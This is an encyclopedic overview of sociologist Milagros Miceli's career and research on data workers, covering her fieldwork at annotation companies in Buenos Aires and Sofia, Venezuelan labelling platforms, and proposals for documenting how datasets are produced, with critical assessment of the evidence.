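# Milagros Miceli: career and research on the workers who produce AI data

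## Education, posts and collaborators

Milagros Miceli is an Argentine sociologist and computer scientist who works in Berlin. She studies the pay and management of people who collect, sort, label and check data for machine learning, and how far those conditions shape the data. She leads a research group at the Weizenbaum Institute, a German centre for research on digital society. She is also research lead at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) and a lecturer at the Technical University of Berlin (TU Berlin). According to her profile by Just Tech, a programme of the US Social Science Research Council, she does ethnographic fieldwork (observing people on site), conducts interviews, and runs projects in which annotators, data collectors and data scientists take part. Although these are sociological methods, she publishes mainly at computer science conferences, so her readers have mostly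 been computer scientists.

### Data work

In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) define data annotation as a "sense-making practice" in which annotators assign meaning to data through labels. For example, developers building software for an insurer to estimate repair costs from photographs of damaged cars need thousands of photographs with the damage already marked. A worker traces the edge of a dented door with the mouse and picks "dent" from a menu. Somebody has to decide whether a shallow mark is a dent or a scratch, and whether a door with both gets one label or two. The client, the company or research team that orders the data, usually sets rules for such cases in written instructions.

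Developers then treat the finished labels as the right answers and call them ground-truth data. In her doctoral dissertation, *Whose Truth?*, Miceli (2022) describes this data as the source of the variables that developers use both to train and to validate most supervised models, which learn from labelled examples. If the instructions told annotators to mark every scratch as a dent, the model will learn to do the same, and it will score well on photographs labelled under the same instructions, even if those instructions were wrong. This is why it matters so much in Miceli's research who sets the right answers.

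Annotation is only one part of data work. In *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) also include generating the data (taking the car photographs, for example) and evaluating a finished model's output. Content moderation, which involves checking posts for violence, hate speech and similar material, is also data work.

Many organisations outsource these tasks, mainly to labour platforms or business process outsourcing companies (BPOs). In *The data-production dispositif*, a post for the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, Miceli and Posada explain that platforms use independent contractors who work from home, while BPOs hire workers on site. The insurer could put its photographs on a platform, where contractors in a dozen countries would each label a few, or send them all to a BPO, where the same team would label them for weeks.

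Miceli described different problems with the two arrangements in *Data workers* (2024), an interview with her own institute, the Weizenbaum Institute. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005 and which she calls the first platform of this sort, workers earn a few cents per task and nothing for the time spent understanding it. Instructions can range from one page to ninety, are often only in English, and tend to be longer for better-paid tasks. A worker in Venezuela may get a different price from a worker in Germany for the same task. Clients can also reject a whole batch, refuse to pay and still keep the data. She gave no figures for how often that happens, so her account is better evidence of what platforms allow than of workers' usual conditions.

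Miceli's main complaint about BPOs is that nobody takes responsibility. Her example is OpenAI's contract with Sama, an outsourcing company whose workers in Kenya had to deal with disturbing material. She says that when workers who developed post-traumatic stress disorder asked for compensation, Sama answered that the material came from OpenAI, and OpenAI answered that it had hired Sama, not the workers.

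Nobody has a good count of data workers. In the same interview, Miceli cited a World Bank estimate of 150 to 430 million and thought the true number was probably not far off. That estimate gives a sense of scale at best, because it includes online gig workers of every kind, such as freelance programmers and designers, and leaves out people employed in BPO offices.

### From sociology to a computer science doctorate

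Miceli studied sociology and communication science at the University of Buenos Aires, according to *Milagros Miceli*, a biography on Sundance Collab, the Sundance Institute's learning site. In Berlin, she earned a Bachelor of Arts from the University of the Arts and a master's degree in sociology from Humboldt University. Her doctorate, from TU Berlin, is in computer science. She completed her dissertation, *Whose Truth? Power, Labor, and the Production of Ground-Truth Data*, in 2022 and received the grade summa cum laude, the highest a German university gives.

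Miceli changed disciplines at the Weizenbaum Institute, where she arrived in about 2018. She told the institute that her research group had until then consisted entirely of computer scientists, and that she had never worked in technology. Her colleagues were building tools to reduce bias in models and techniques for explaining what models do, while she wanted to know who the people behind the systems were. She looked at data scientists first, then noticed that hardly anyone in the field was looking at the workers who supplied their data. When she began interviewing those workers in 2018, many did not recognise the term "machine learning", although they were producing the data for it.

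Miceli says that two groups of researchers were writing about data work at the time and that neither read the other. Labour sociologists wrote about wages and conditions without asking how these affected the data. Computer scientists wrote about the data and saw annotators as a source of bias that the people in charge should contain with tighter rules and closer monitoring. Miceli objects to the second approach partly on practical grounds. She argues that watching and restricting workers more makes their jobs worse and loses whatever they could have said about the images they label. She thinks workers would produce better data if they had more room to deliberate and talk to each other. She also rejects the goal of removing bias altogether, because she thinks all data is biased and the real problem is how to deal with it.

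Interviews and observation can support fairly directly the claim that tight control makes the work worse. The claim that better conditions produce better data is harder to establish because it needs a comparison, which Miceli was still planning in 2024. She wanted to measure whether models perform better when workers earn more, when they get instructions in their own language, and when they are employees instead of platform contractors. She wanted numbers because, in her view, few engineers read or trust qualitative research. Although her doctorate is in another field, she still calls herself a sociologist first because of the methods she uses and the questions she asks.

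### The Weizenbaum Institute and DAIR

The Weizenbaum Institute was about a year old when Miceli joined. A consortium from Berlin and Brandenburg opened it in September 2017, after winning a national competition, with money from Germany's Federal Ministry of Education and Research. It is named after Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote one of the first chatbots and later became a critic of his field. Its researchers come from law, the social sciences, economics, computing and design, which helps explain how a sociologist came to join a group of programmers.

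Miceli was a researcher at the Weizenbaum Institute while she worked on her doctorate, according to the author note *Milagros Miceli* at the Lamarr Institute, a German machine-learning centre. She has headed the Weizenbaum Institute's group "Data, Algorithmic Systems, and Ethics" since at least April 2024. The institute's profile *Dr. Milagros Miceli* gives TU Berlin as her organisation, so lists that place her at either the university or the institute are right.

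Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her research on bias in face recognition, founded DAIR in December 2021 to do AI research outside the large technology companies. Miceli had joined by May 2022, when she and Posada released a paper that listed DAIR among her affiliations, alongside TU Berlin and the Weizenbaum Institute, the only two she had listed in 2020. She started at DAIR as a researcher and still had that title in the author note to her 2024 article for UntoldMag, *"I hope this isn't for weapons." How Syrian data workers train AI*. The DAIR Institute's page *Milagros Miceli* now lists her as research lead, so the promotion probably came in 2024 or later.

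Miceli is principal investigator of the Data Workers' Inquiry, in which data workers study their own workplaces. In an article about the project, she and Dinika name its funders as DAIR, the Weizenbaum Institute and TU Berlin, the three places where she holds a post. Sundance Collab also lists the Ford Foundation, the European Parliament and the German research ministry as funders of her research.

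### Collaborators

Her most frequent co-author is Tianling Yang, who was with her at TU Berlin and the Weizenbaum Institute in 2020. In November 2025, the computer science bibliography dblp listed sixteen journal and conference publications by Miceli, eight of them with Yang. The two also wrote a 2024 paper, with no other co-authors, about "guilds" of workers on a Chinese data work platform. Martin Schuessler, a human-computer interaction researcher with the same two affiliations in 2020, worked with them on the first of the eight papers and on a 2021 paper about documenting image datasets.

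Among Miceli's collaborators, Julián Posada is the specialist in platforms. He was a doctoral student at the University of Toronto when they began publishing together in 2021. Their 2022 paper combines his experience of three platforms in Venezuela with hers of a BPO in Argentina. He is now an assistant professor of American studies at Yale (Hendrix, 2026, *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*). His book *Platform Extractivism* came out in October 2026. In the preface to an extract from it, *Data Work and Platform Extractivism*, Posada (2026) explains that he set out to study data work across Latin America during the Covid-19 pandemic but concentrated on Venezuela because most of the workers he met were there. He interviewed 38 of them and analysed web traffic and annotation instructions. A good part of what Miceli has published about platforms, as opposed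 to BPOs, draws on her work with him.

Alex Hanna, a sociologist who left Google for DAIR in 2022, has written three papers with Miceli, the first before either had joined the institute. Gebru co-wrote the most recent, a 2025 study of what moderators need to know to judge harmful posts. In 2022, Gebru and Miceli also wrote an essay for a general audience with Adrienne Williams, a former Amazon delivery driver who became a research fellow at DAIR. In the version that DataGénero, a Latin American group working on data and gender, published in 2023, the three argue that "AI first" companies depend on badly paid and closely watched workers, from data labellers to content moderators. They add that some start-ups hire people to pose as chatbots, and they cite an investment fund's survey of 2,830 European start-ups in which 40% made no significant use of AI. The survey supports this claim less than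 it appears to, because a company can exaggerate its use of AI without having a hidden workforce.

Miceli edits the publications of the Data Workers' Inquiry with four people who are not listed among her co-authors on dblp. Adio Dinika is a DAIR researcher who works on digital labour. Krystal Kauffman has done data work on Mechanical Turk and has organised other workers there through the group Turkopticon. Camilla Salim Wagner and Laurenz Sachenbacher were also among Miceli's co-authors on a 2024 report for the Left group in the European Parliament about who labels data for European AI. Kauffman and Miceli both appear in *Ghost in the Machine*, a documentary by Valerie Veatch. Sundance Collab put them on a panel about the film with Richard Mathenge and Mophat Okinyi, two Kenyans who had moderated content for OpenAI through Sama.

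### Recognition

In August 2025 TIME magazine named Miceli one of its 100 most influential people in AI, in the category "Shapers". According to the citation, quoted in the Weizenbaum Institute's *Milagros Miceli among TIME's 100 Most Influential People in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), she had grown uncomfortable because she was winning praise while "nothing was changing in the invisible lives of her subjects". TIME's editors chose her for the Data Workers' Inquiry, which by then had been public for just over a year.

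On 6 October 2025, the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* included Miceli in its list of the city's 100 most important scientists. She was one of seven people in the instalment on social questions. The Berlin University Alliance reprinted her entry in *The 100 most important heads in Berlin academia. Edition 6* (2025). The entry opens with her earlier TIME listing, which probably contributed to her selection.

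She held the same posts in May 2026, when she spoke at re:publica, a conference on digital society in Berlin, in a session with Sabine Pfeiffer on technology, power and labour. Her speaker biography, re:publica's *Milagros Miceli*, also credits her work with informing policy in Europe and Latin America, but does not name a law or decision.

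## Fieldwork in two data-labelling companies

After several weeks of fieldwork at two annotation companies in 2019, Miceli and colleagues concluded in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* that labels largely follow the wishes of paying clients. They were responding to the view that biased labels come mainly from annotators' own prejudices, as when an annotator who assumes that doctors are men labels a woman in a white coat as a nurse. They argue that this view leaves out the people who tell annotators what to write. Miceli has built on the paper's conclusion ever since, including in her analysis of task instructions and dataset documentation.

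### Two offices and 24 interviews

Both companies practise what the industry calls impact sourcing, hiring people from poor or vulnerable groups and selling their work at low prices. The one in Buenos Aires, which the team visited in June 2019, employed about 200 data workers, mainly young people from slums and very poor neighbourhoods. It gave them steady salaries and benefits, which is unusual in an industry that relies on contractors. But the workers earned $1.70 an hour, the legal minimum, which left them well below the poverty line in a year of roughly 54% inflation. They also complained about fixed shifts and not being able to work from home.

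The company in Sofia was much smaller. In July 2019 it had three salaried employees and about 60 freelancers, nearly all of them refugees and migrants from the Middle East. The freelancers worked mostly from home, at hours they chose, and earned a fee per picture or sometimes per annotation.

While in Sofia, the team decided to look more closely at how a client's wishes turn into a task. They interviewed managers at larger impact sourcing companies in Iraq, Kenya and India, and four employees of a Berlin computer vision firm that buys labelled images. They analysed 24 interviews in all, together with field notes and documents such as clients' instructions.

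They used grounded theory, a method in which researchers build an explanation from their material instead of testing an existing hypothesis. First they tagged passages with 28 short codes, such as "briefing", "speed" and "clients". Then they grouped the codes into seven categories, checking each grouping against the transcripts. Finally they chose one idea to connect several categories and called it "imposition of meaning". They followed the constructivist version of the method, in which researchers accept that they partly create their findings through their own choices and their contact with participants. A study like this can show how a process works and how the people in it understand it, but not how common the process is.

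### From the client's request to the label

In a typical project, a Spanish client hired the company in Sofia to mark damage on photographs of cars. The client sent a PDF with step-by-step instructions and example pictures, and supplied software built for the job. Eva, the company's founder, believed the labels were for an insurance app. Ali, who ran the project day to day, did not know what they were for and had not asked. Both names are code names.

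Ali picked five annotators and called them into the office. Eva explained the instructions in English, and he translated for those who needed Arabic. The annotators then tried the task while he walked around answering questions. They chose the damaged part, such as a door or a tyre, from a list in a sidebar, drew a polygon around the damage, and classified its type and severity. After that they worked from home and sent Ali their questions on Slack. He reviewed their pictures daily. If the polygons were poor or two people labelled similar damage differently, he called them back in for what Eva described as "alignment meetings". She wanted "the standardization of everyone's understanding", and she made the final check herself.

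An annotator still had to judge where a scratch ended and how bad it was, but the client had already decided which kinds of damage existed, and Ali and Eva settled the doubtful cases. In Buenos Aires, questions went through more people, passing from the annotator to a reviewer, a team leader, a quality analyst and then the client. When Miceli and colleagues asked staff and managers what "quality" meant, their answers amounted to doing what the client expects, and nobody kept a proper record of who had decided what.

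One project in Buenos Aires gave the annotators much more freedom. A large local corporation was trying out several annotation companies by having each one count and classify the vehicles in video from a petrol station, and it let them choose the categories. Three annotators, a reviewer, a team leader and a quality analyst worked on an hour of footage. Some soon lost count, so they agreed on five categories: cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans. Then they added pick-ups, SUVs and semi-trucks, and argued about whether an SUV was a car and whether ambulances needed their own category.

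The annotators did not much enjoy the freedom. Elisabeth, the reviewer, said they were not used to such ambiguity, and several worried about what the client expected. Nati, the quality analyst, said they tried "to guess what the client would value the most". She also considered the price. Giving each annotator a single category to count saved a lot of time but left nobody to check the counts, and she said the client would not pay for cross-checking. This is some of the best evidence in the study because the client shaped the result without giving any instructions about categories.

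In the third project, a Bulgarian computer vision company wanted faces labelled in what looked like private phone pictures, including selfies and family groups, for a facial recognition model. Its instructions fitted in a short email. Annotators had to draw a box around each face, mark it as male or female, and assign it an age band and one of seven ethnicities: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino or "Afroamerican". The list had no separate entry for people from the Middle East, where almost all the labelling company's workers came from. Ali found the task easy and said it was the one project nobody had asked him about. When the researcher objected that she would struggle to tell whether someone was over 65, he zoomed in on the skin around a woman's eyes and said everything was clear.

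Eva saw a problem with the project and called it one of her most controversial. But she doubted that clients would spend time or money on such questions. If her team was unsure about a label, it asked the client and did as it was told. An intern at the company thought clients would rather have a supplier that "doesn't ask too many questions". The intern also thought her colleagues lacked the words to explain race and gender categories to refugees with a different mother tongue.

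### Symbolic power

Miceli and colleagues draw on the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu to interpret these scenes as an "imposition of meaning". Bourdieu used "symbolic power" for the authority to impose classifications that then seem natural. He called such classifications arbitrary, by which he meant that they serve the interests of powerful people, not that they are random. He thought this authority depends on people accepting it as legitimate and not noticing that the classifications could have been different.

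In both offices, the team found that annotators mostly thought the labels were self-evident. They also thought it natural that the client should decide, since the client was paying and knew what the product was for. Elisabeth remembered an earlier project in which she had been certain of her interpretation until the client rejected it. She concluded that she "had been wrong all along", rather than that she and the client had disagreed. If annotators question neither the labels nor the client's right to set them, the client's commercial priorities can shape the dataset without anyone having to impose them.

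The argument is weak where it infers that labels were imposed on annotators from the fact that they accepted them. An annotator may accept a label simply because it is obvious, and Bourdieu's theory isn't needed to explain why she labels a tyre as a tyre. The team reports that the clients' labels matched what annotators saw in most cases, so clients seldom had to overrule anyone. It is also hard to say what would count as evidence against the theory, because objections would show a struggle over meaning and a lack of objections would show that the imposition worked. One of the 28 codes covered such struggles, including moments of subversion by labellers, but none of the three projects includes an act of subversion.

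The argument is much more convincing for the faces. Ethnicity does not divide naturally into seven categories, the client could easily have chosen different ones, and workers who did not obviously fit any of them treated the list as plain fact.

### Limits of the evidence

The team chose companies with traditional management partly because they expected labelling decisions to be easier to trace there, and partly because impact sourcing companies were the most willing to give them access. They also expected tensions over power to be more visible among vulnerable workers. Finding hierarchy in these offices is therefore weak evidence about the industry as a whole. The managers in Iraq, Kenya and India described similar layers of hierarchy, but they also worked in impact sourcing.

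Both companies required non-disclosure agreements. The client in the car project also wanted its exact labels kept secret as a strategic advantage, so readers cannot judge whether its categories were contestable.

Language was a significant problem in the Sofia interviews. Most annotators there spoke low to intermediate English, and the interviews were in English, sometimes with another worker translating. The researcher simplified her questions and asked people to demonstrate tasks on screen. But part of the case for naturalised labels rests on short answers like Ali's "it's easy", and a person with little English may say that because he lacks the words for a fuller answer. The Buenos Aires interviews were in Spanish and did not have this problem.

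The study also contains little first-hand evidence about clients, since the Berlin firm was not a customer of any of the annotation companies. A later study of the people who order data, *The Problems with Proxies* (2024), describes requesters who rely on untested assumptions about workers and on improvised qualification tests.

The largest gap is that the team measured nothing about the labels. They did not compare two annotators' labels for the same picture, or train a model. Their evidence supports the claim that clients constrain annotators, but it cannot show whether power differentials or annotators' subjectivities shape datasets more. Yet Miceli and Schuessler wrote in the Lamarr Institute's *Data Annotation for Computer Vision* (2021) that power differentials shape datasets "much more than annotators' subjectivities".

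### The case for these employers

Most interviewees in Sofia were satisfied with their pay and flexible conditions, although many wanted steadier work. Workers at both companies found their jobs easier with precise instructions and fewer labelling classes, especially because deadlines were short. Miceli and colleagues acknowledge that the hierarchy guided workers as well as constraining them.

Better evidence on earnings comes from Kenya. *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya* (Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft, 2021) reports a randomised trial at Sama, the outsourcing company that later worked for OpenAI. Applicants received training in digital work, the same training plus a referral for a job at Sama, or neither. The sample was 1,115 low-income young people, and training with a referral raised earnings by 37%, according to *The Impact of Tech-Training and Job Referrals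 for Youth in Kenya*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in such trials. That is a large gain, and critics of the industry should take it seriously. It is consistent with the 2020 findings, because a job can pay better than the alternatives and still give the worker no say over the labels. Miceli came to doubt that her research had done much for the workers in it.

### Later evidence on instructions

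Other researchers have since found much the same control elsewhere. Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues (2023) observed two outsourcing centres in India in the summer of 2022. Managers there counted nearly everything, including tasks, working time and quality. The team found that clients used these counts to assert authority over the work, which left annotators little discretion.

Experiments have filled part of the gap in measurement. In *Quality Assured*, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2024) had 216 annotators at four companies outline surgical instruments in video frames, using instructions that ranged from 168 words to 961 words with pictures. Better instructions improved the outlines substantially, but the companies' reviewers improved them very little. With the longer instructions, review raised the median score by less than 2% at two companies and not at all at the other two. These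 results fit the claim that the client's instructions matter most, but they also suggest that the layers of review between client and annotator, which the 2020 study describes, may not change many labels. The client's influence also made the labels more accurate in this experiment, so instructions should not be seen only as impositions.

Instructions also affect what annotators mention. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) gave people one of four sets of instructions for captioning images. Four kinds of information that captions often leave out all became more common when the instructions explicitly asked for them. Such effects can carry through to the model. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) collected labels for hate speech and offensive language in tweets under five versions of the task. The share of tweets labelled as hateful or offensive differed between versions, and so did the predictions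 of models trained on the labels.

None of this shows that power over workers is the cause. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026), researchers had seven language models label 3,000 tweets under twelve task designs. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, median agreement was 0.91 within a design and 0.76 across designs. Language models aren't employees, so a task's design can evidently shift labels even without an employment relationship. Hierarchy may still explain why human annotators seldom challenge the design.

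### Later evidence on annotators

The most direct challenge comes from Scheuerman, Woodruff and Brubaker (2025) in *How Data Workers Shape Datasets*. They interviewed and observed freelancers and BPO employees who collected and labelled images involving identity, such as demographic categories and clothing. Workers' own perspectives did enter the data, and social biases resulted when clients' instructions did not address those perspectives. Workers' perspectives could also have entered the data in the 2020 study's face project, where annotators added five keywords of their own choice to each picture. The annotator responsible said these were mostly "pretty obvious", and nobody checked whether a colleague would have chosen the same ones.

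Research on text labelling supports the same conclusion, although the differences between annotators are hard to predict from their demographics. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement, describes stable individual tendencies but finds that demographic attributes explain them inconsistently. It also cites a finding that annotators contradict themselves about a quarter of the time. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of posts about US elections, the association between labels and where annotators lived was only about 0.08 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Recruiting by demographic group may therefore not capture much of the difference between annotators.

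A statistical model in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why each side misses what the other finds. It treats each label as the true answer plus errors from the difficulty of the item, the annotator's lasting tendencies, and passing conditions such as tiredness. The paper reports evidence of all three errors in a text dataset. But if every annotator follows the same instructions, a skew in those instructions moves all the labels together, so it creates no disagreement and the model cannot separate it from the truth. Studies of disagreement are therefore poorly suited to detecting client power, while fieldwork on a single chain of command can easily miss differences between annotators.

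Pay can also hide those differences. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers, describes workers who suppress their own judgement and guess what the requester wants because they might otherwise lose their pay. This is very close to what Nati said about the petrol station, though Posada, Miceli's frequent collaborator, co-wrote the review.

Whether a client should standardise people's judgements depends on what the labels are for. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, distinguishes prescriptive guidelines, under which everyone applies one interpretation, from descriptive ones, meant to record how people differ. An insurer pricing repairs has good reason to want prescriptive guidelines, and Eva's alignment meetings served it well. It is much less clear that one interpretation is worth having when workers label ethnicity in family photographs.

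Agreement between annotators would not settle that, because they can all misread a concept in the same way, as Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) point out in *Data Annotation as Measurement*. The paper separates annotators' mistakes from unclear instructions, data that lack the necessary information, and judgements that depend on personal values. A photograph often cannot show whether a woman is 64 or 66, however well Ali briefs his team. Managers who confuse these problems can harm annotators. The paper cites a 2025 study in which managers blamed annotators for low agreement and refused to pay many of them, even though the task was the more likely cause.

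## Task instructions, platforms and dataset documentation

The annotators in Buenos Aires and Sofia could ask a manager when an instruction was unclear, but workers on labour platforms often have nobody to ask. In *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada studied both arrangements, at three platforms operating in Venezuela and at the Buenos Aires company Miceli had visited in 2019, which they call Alamo. Much of the paper is about why workers follow instructions that make little sense to them.

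A dispositif, in Michel Foucault's work, is a set of texts, practices, tools and institutions that shape what people can know and do. Prisons and academia are examples. Foucault never set out a method for studying dispositifs, so Miceli and Posada adapted one from later discourse researchers, who look at what people say or write, what they do, and the objects they use. In data work, these are mainly clients' instructions, dealings between workers, managers and clients, and the software and scores.

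The two collected 210 instruction documents and drew on 55 interviews: ten with workers at Alamo, 31 with platform workers in Venezuela, six with managers at other outsourcing companies and eight with people who order data. They also signed up to the platforms, code-named Clickrating, Tasksource and Workerhub, and did tasks themselves. They found the Venezuelan workers through Facebook and Discord groups, so the study has little evidence about people who work without such contacts.

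### Why workers comply

In one task, workers had to choose a race for each face in photographs meant for facial recognition. The options were "White, African American, Latinx or Hispanic, Asian, Indian, Ambiguous". Workers could choose the last "ONLY if you cannot identify the RACE of the person in the image". Many of those interviewed said this kind of classification made no sense to them. The categories fit Venezuela poorly, since a Black Venezuelan is not African American and "Latinx or Hispanic" describes nearly everyone there. Miceli and Posada trace the list to US law on protected groups and suspect that the client mainly wanted to reduce its legal risk. That is plausible, but they inferred the motive from the list rather than learning it from the client.

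The software left workers no way to object. Tasksource and Workerhub, which both offered such tasks, showed a fixed set of labels in a sidebar and an accuracy score at the top of the screen. The platforms checked accuracy by giving workers the same item twice and by comparing their answers with existing labels. They apparently also compared workers with each other and took the most common answer as correct. A worker who marked every Black Venezuelan "Ambiguous" because the categories were wrong would probably have failed the comparisons with existing labels and with other workers.

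One client warned that workers who gave "low quality responses will be banned and not paid", and every platform worker in the study reported frequent bans from tasks. The platforms paid out only after a worker had earned a minimum of $5 to $12, so anyone expelled before then lost the money. Juan, a Workerhub worker, lost his account although his accuracy was high. He never learned why and believed that asking would get him banned too.

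Platform workers earned about $20 a week on average, when Venezuela's minimum wage was about $1 a month. Rodrigo had given up a job as an IT consultant because platforms paid in dollars. Olivia, who had diabetes, bought her insulin with what she earned on Tasksource and had no other income, so she could not risk arguing about a label.

Workers warned their groups about faulty tasks and wrote guides in Spanish, because most instructions were in English or badly translated. The guides also explained how to keep a high score, which often meant giving the answer most other workers gave. This made the platforms' third check less informative, since workers who follow the same guide will agree even when the guide is wrong.

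Alamo's workers had a regular salary and their written instructions contained no threats, but they still deferred to the client, as Miceli and colleagues had found in 2020. Bans and piece rates may therefore make workers more obedient, but workers can be obedient without them. Alamo's workers also had few other chances of a desk job, so the comparison cannot show whether they deferred out of economic dependence or a sincere belief that the client knew best.

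Some of this control has a good reason. A Tasksource worker, Cecilia, remembered trainers telling her to "think like a machine", because a self-driving car might make a dangerous mistake if she labelled a police car as an ordinary one. But clients also make mistakes in their instructions. Those for another road-labelling task covered pedestrians sitting on the ground but left out people lying down, until the client sent an update. Annotators are well placed to notice such gaps, but only Clickrating, of the three platforms, let them comment.

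Miceli and Posada argue that clients would gain from treating workers better. Clients told them that BPOs cost more than platforms but deliver better quality. These clients attributed the quality to stable teams and direct contact with managers, so their answers are weak evidence that higher pay alone would improve the labels.

### Bias or power

In *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021) argue that researchers should examine clients and companies as closely as they examine annotators. "Studying up" is the anthropologist Laura Nader's term for research on powerful people. Gonzalo, a Workerhub worker, said that a client would not count "kick the latinos out" as hateful, although a Latino would read it differently. Many computer scientists would call his reading annotator bias and try to remove it, but Miceli and her co-authors argue that this misidentifies the problem.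 They reject three premises that they attribute to research on worker bias.

The first premise is that data should match an absolute truth, so any departure from it is bias. Miceli and colleagues respond that people always make data for some purpose and from some point of view. In 2015 Facebook cancelled the accounts of hundreds of Indigenous North Americans because its software did not accept their names as real. More Indigenous names in the training data might have fixed the software, but Miceli and colleagues also ask who decides what a real name is and whether Facebook needs a real-name policy at all.

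Researchers can measure bias without believing in absolute truth, though, by comparing a system's error rates for different groups against a standard that its makers accept. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru did this in 2018 and found that commercial gender classifiers had error rates up to 44 times as high for darker-skinned women as for lighter-skinned men. Miceli and colleagues cite this result, which interviews could not have produced. Even if all data is biased, as they say, researchers still need a way to tell which of two datasets is worse. In *Position*, Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff argue that people construct every ground truth and that datasets become more reliable when their makers discuss the choices behind them, a view that fits both sides.

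The second premise, that workers are free enough for their own opinions to shape the labels, is partly true. Against it, Miceli and colleagues cite workers like Melba, a retired Venezuelan whose monthly pension was worth about a dollar, "not enough to buy half a dozen eggs". She was unlikely to risk her account over a matter of interpretation. But Scheuerman and colleagues later found that workers' views do affect the labels where instructions leave gaps.

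The third premise is that workers' subjectivity makes data worse. Gonzalo is a good counterexample, because his disagreement gave the client information about the category. But a worker who despises a minority will also disagree with the client's definition of hate speech, and the client has good reason to filter out that worker's labels. Researchers need a way to tell these two kinds of disagreement apart, and the commentary does not offer one.

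Their best argument, which doesn't depend on any of this, is that measuring bias in the data cannot settle whether anyone should build a facial recognition system. One that works equally well for everyone can still help an oppressive government watch people, and may help it more once the errors are gone.

Few people who measure bias would claim that it can. Miceli and colleagues concede that debiasing sometimes reduces harm, and they want the two kinds of research to cooperate. Some bias research also looks beyond annotators. *A survey on bias in machine learning research* (2023) sorts possible sources of bias by the stage of research at which they arise. Much of the dispute is therefore about what to study first. In a 2021 post for the Lamarr Institute, Miceli and Schuessler argued that methods for reducing annotators' bias will be only partly effective while researchers ignore how companies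 produce the data. That is easier to defend than the claim that bias is the wrong subject.

### Writing down how data came about

If clients' choices shape data, someone should record those choices, as Miceli and colleagues had already urged in 2020. They wanted annotation companies and clients to share the work of documentation, and suggested independent quality seals because no law gave companies a reason to document their data.

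The best-known tool for documenting datasets is Datasheets for Datasets, a questionnaire by Gebru and others that a dataset's creators fill in. One question is whether the dataset identifies groups, for example by race or age. The makers of the face dataset could answer by listing their six labels. In *Studying Up*, Miceli and colleagues say the answer should also explain how annotators matched a face to a label. They think the questionnaire separates a dataset's creators too sharply from its "consumers", because a client who writes the instructions and later corrects the labels is both.

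*Documenting Computer Vision Datasets* (2021), by Miceli, Yang, Schuessler and others, examines why companies document so little. Clients often regard the information as a trade secret, and companies see documentation as optional, slow and expensive. Miceli and her colleagues call for "reflexive" documentation, which should prompt people to question their categories and the hierarchy that produced them. They note that a list of racial categories alone does not reveal the assumptions behind them.

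In *Documenting Data Production Processes* (2022), Miceli, Yang and colleagues tried to design such records with the workers. The project took two and a half years and involved Alamo and the Sofia company, which they call Action Data. They used 33 interviews, 19 of them from 2019, and held five online workshops in October and November 2021. By then Action Data had stopped relying on refugees in Bulgaria, and workers in Syria, recruited by a partner organisation, carried out 90% of its projects.

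Both companies brought prototypes that their managers had designed. In 2019, Alamo had mostly recorded workers' errors, which its quality department turned into a scoreboard visible to the whole company. After the researchers criticised this, Alamo set up a wiki for each project so that workers could learn about its tools, methods and purpose. Some clients then began using and editing the wikis, and the largest client kept asking for additions, which left Sole, a team leader, wondering "who am I doing this for?"

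Action Data's main prototype was a form called the Scope of Work. It set out each side's duties, deadlines and payments, so that a client could not add demands later and claim they had been there from the start. Two further templates described the finished dataset and the problems that came up during the work. All three were in English, which most of the Syrian workers could not read.

The most revealing exercise was a role play in which three researchers from a Nordic university played the annotators. They had hired Action Data to label thermal video of a harbour for a system that would raise the alarm when somebody fell into the water. In their role as annotators, they said they would need to know the classes, the difficult cases and how precise the outlines had to be. The real annotators added that they would also want to know how much they would earn, and whether the data could harm the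 people in it or the workers who had to look at it.

Pay came up again on the last day, when the Syrian workers met without managers or clients. Action Data divided each project's payment equally among the team, however much each person had done. Workers had no say in the size of the team, so they wanted the records to state how many people were on a project and what it paid. Alamo's salaried workers asked more about what clients expected, because those expectations affected their performance reviews.

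Workers at both companies also wanted to know who the client was, where the data came from and what model it was for. They asked for a dated log of changes and a final report on what the team had learned. The Syrian workers hoped to use that report to tell clients whether the price had been fair. They also wanted warnings about violent or offensive material. Clients may need help with these warnings, since *Locating Risk* (2025), based on interviews with 23 people who design data tasks, concludes that designers need support in recognising risks to workers' well-being and telling workers about them.

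### One record for several groups

Miceli and colleagues describe a good project record as a "boundary object", something stable enough for different groups to recognise but usable by each for its own purposes. Their example is a city map, on which a botanist looks for gardens and an administrator for district borders. A client could use a project record to check whether the labels follow the instructions, while a worker could use it to look up the pay or object to a category. The groups do not have to agree, and Miceli and colleagues want the record to preserve their conflicting views, whereas the platforms' software discards minority answers.

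The comparison with a map is limited because the botanist's use of the map does not harm the administrator, whereas a record of low pay or of workers' objections can embarrass a client or cost it money. The idea explains how one document can serve several groups, but not why the most powerful group would share it.

Alamo's workers asked for the complete wikis, but managers replied that clients wanted parts of them kept confidential. Some workers had not known they could look at other projects' wikis. The extra writing fell to Alamo's staff, and one team leader said they had gone from "not documenting at all to documenting everything". Gathering the information for an update could take weeks.

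The researchers ran into the same barriers. Alamo repeatedly refused to invite a client to the workshops and turned down a session for workers alone, citing scheduling problems. Its workers therefore spoke in front of their managers, which may partly explain why they said less about pay than the Syrians did.

Miceli and colleagues did not measure whether the new records improved labels, wages or hours, but they report some changes. Action Data set up a machine-learning course for its workers after the first round of feedback. The researchers also helped the Syrian workers bring up pay with management, although the paper does not give the outcome. At Alamo, the effect workers described most clearly was a heavier workload.

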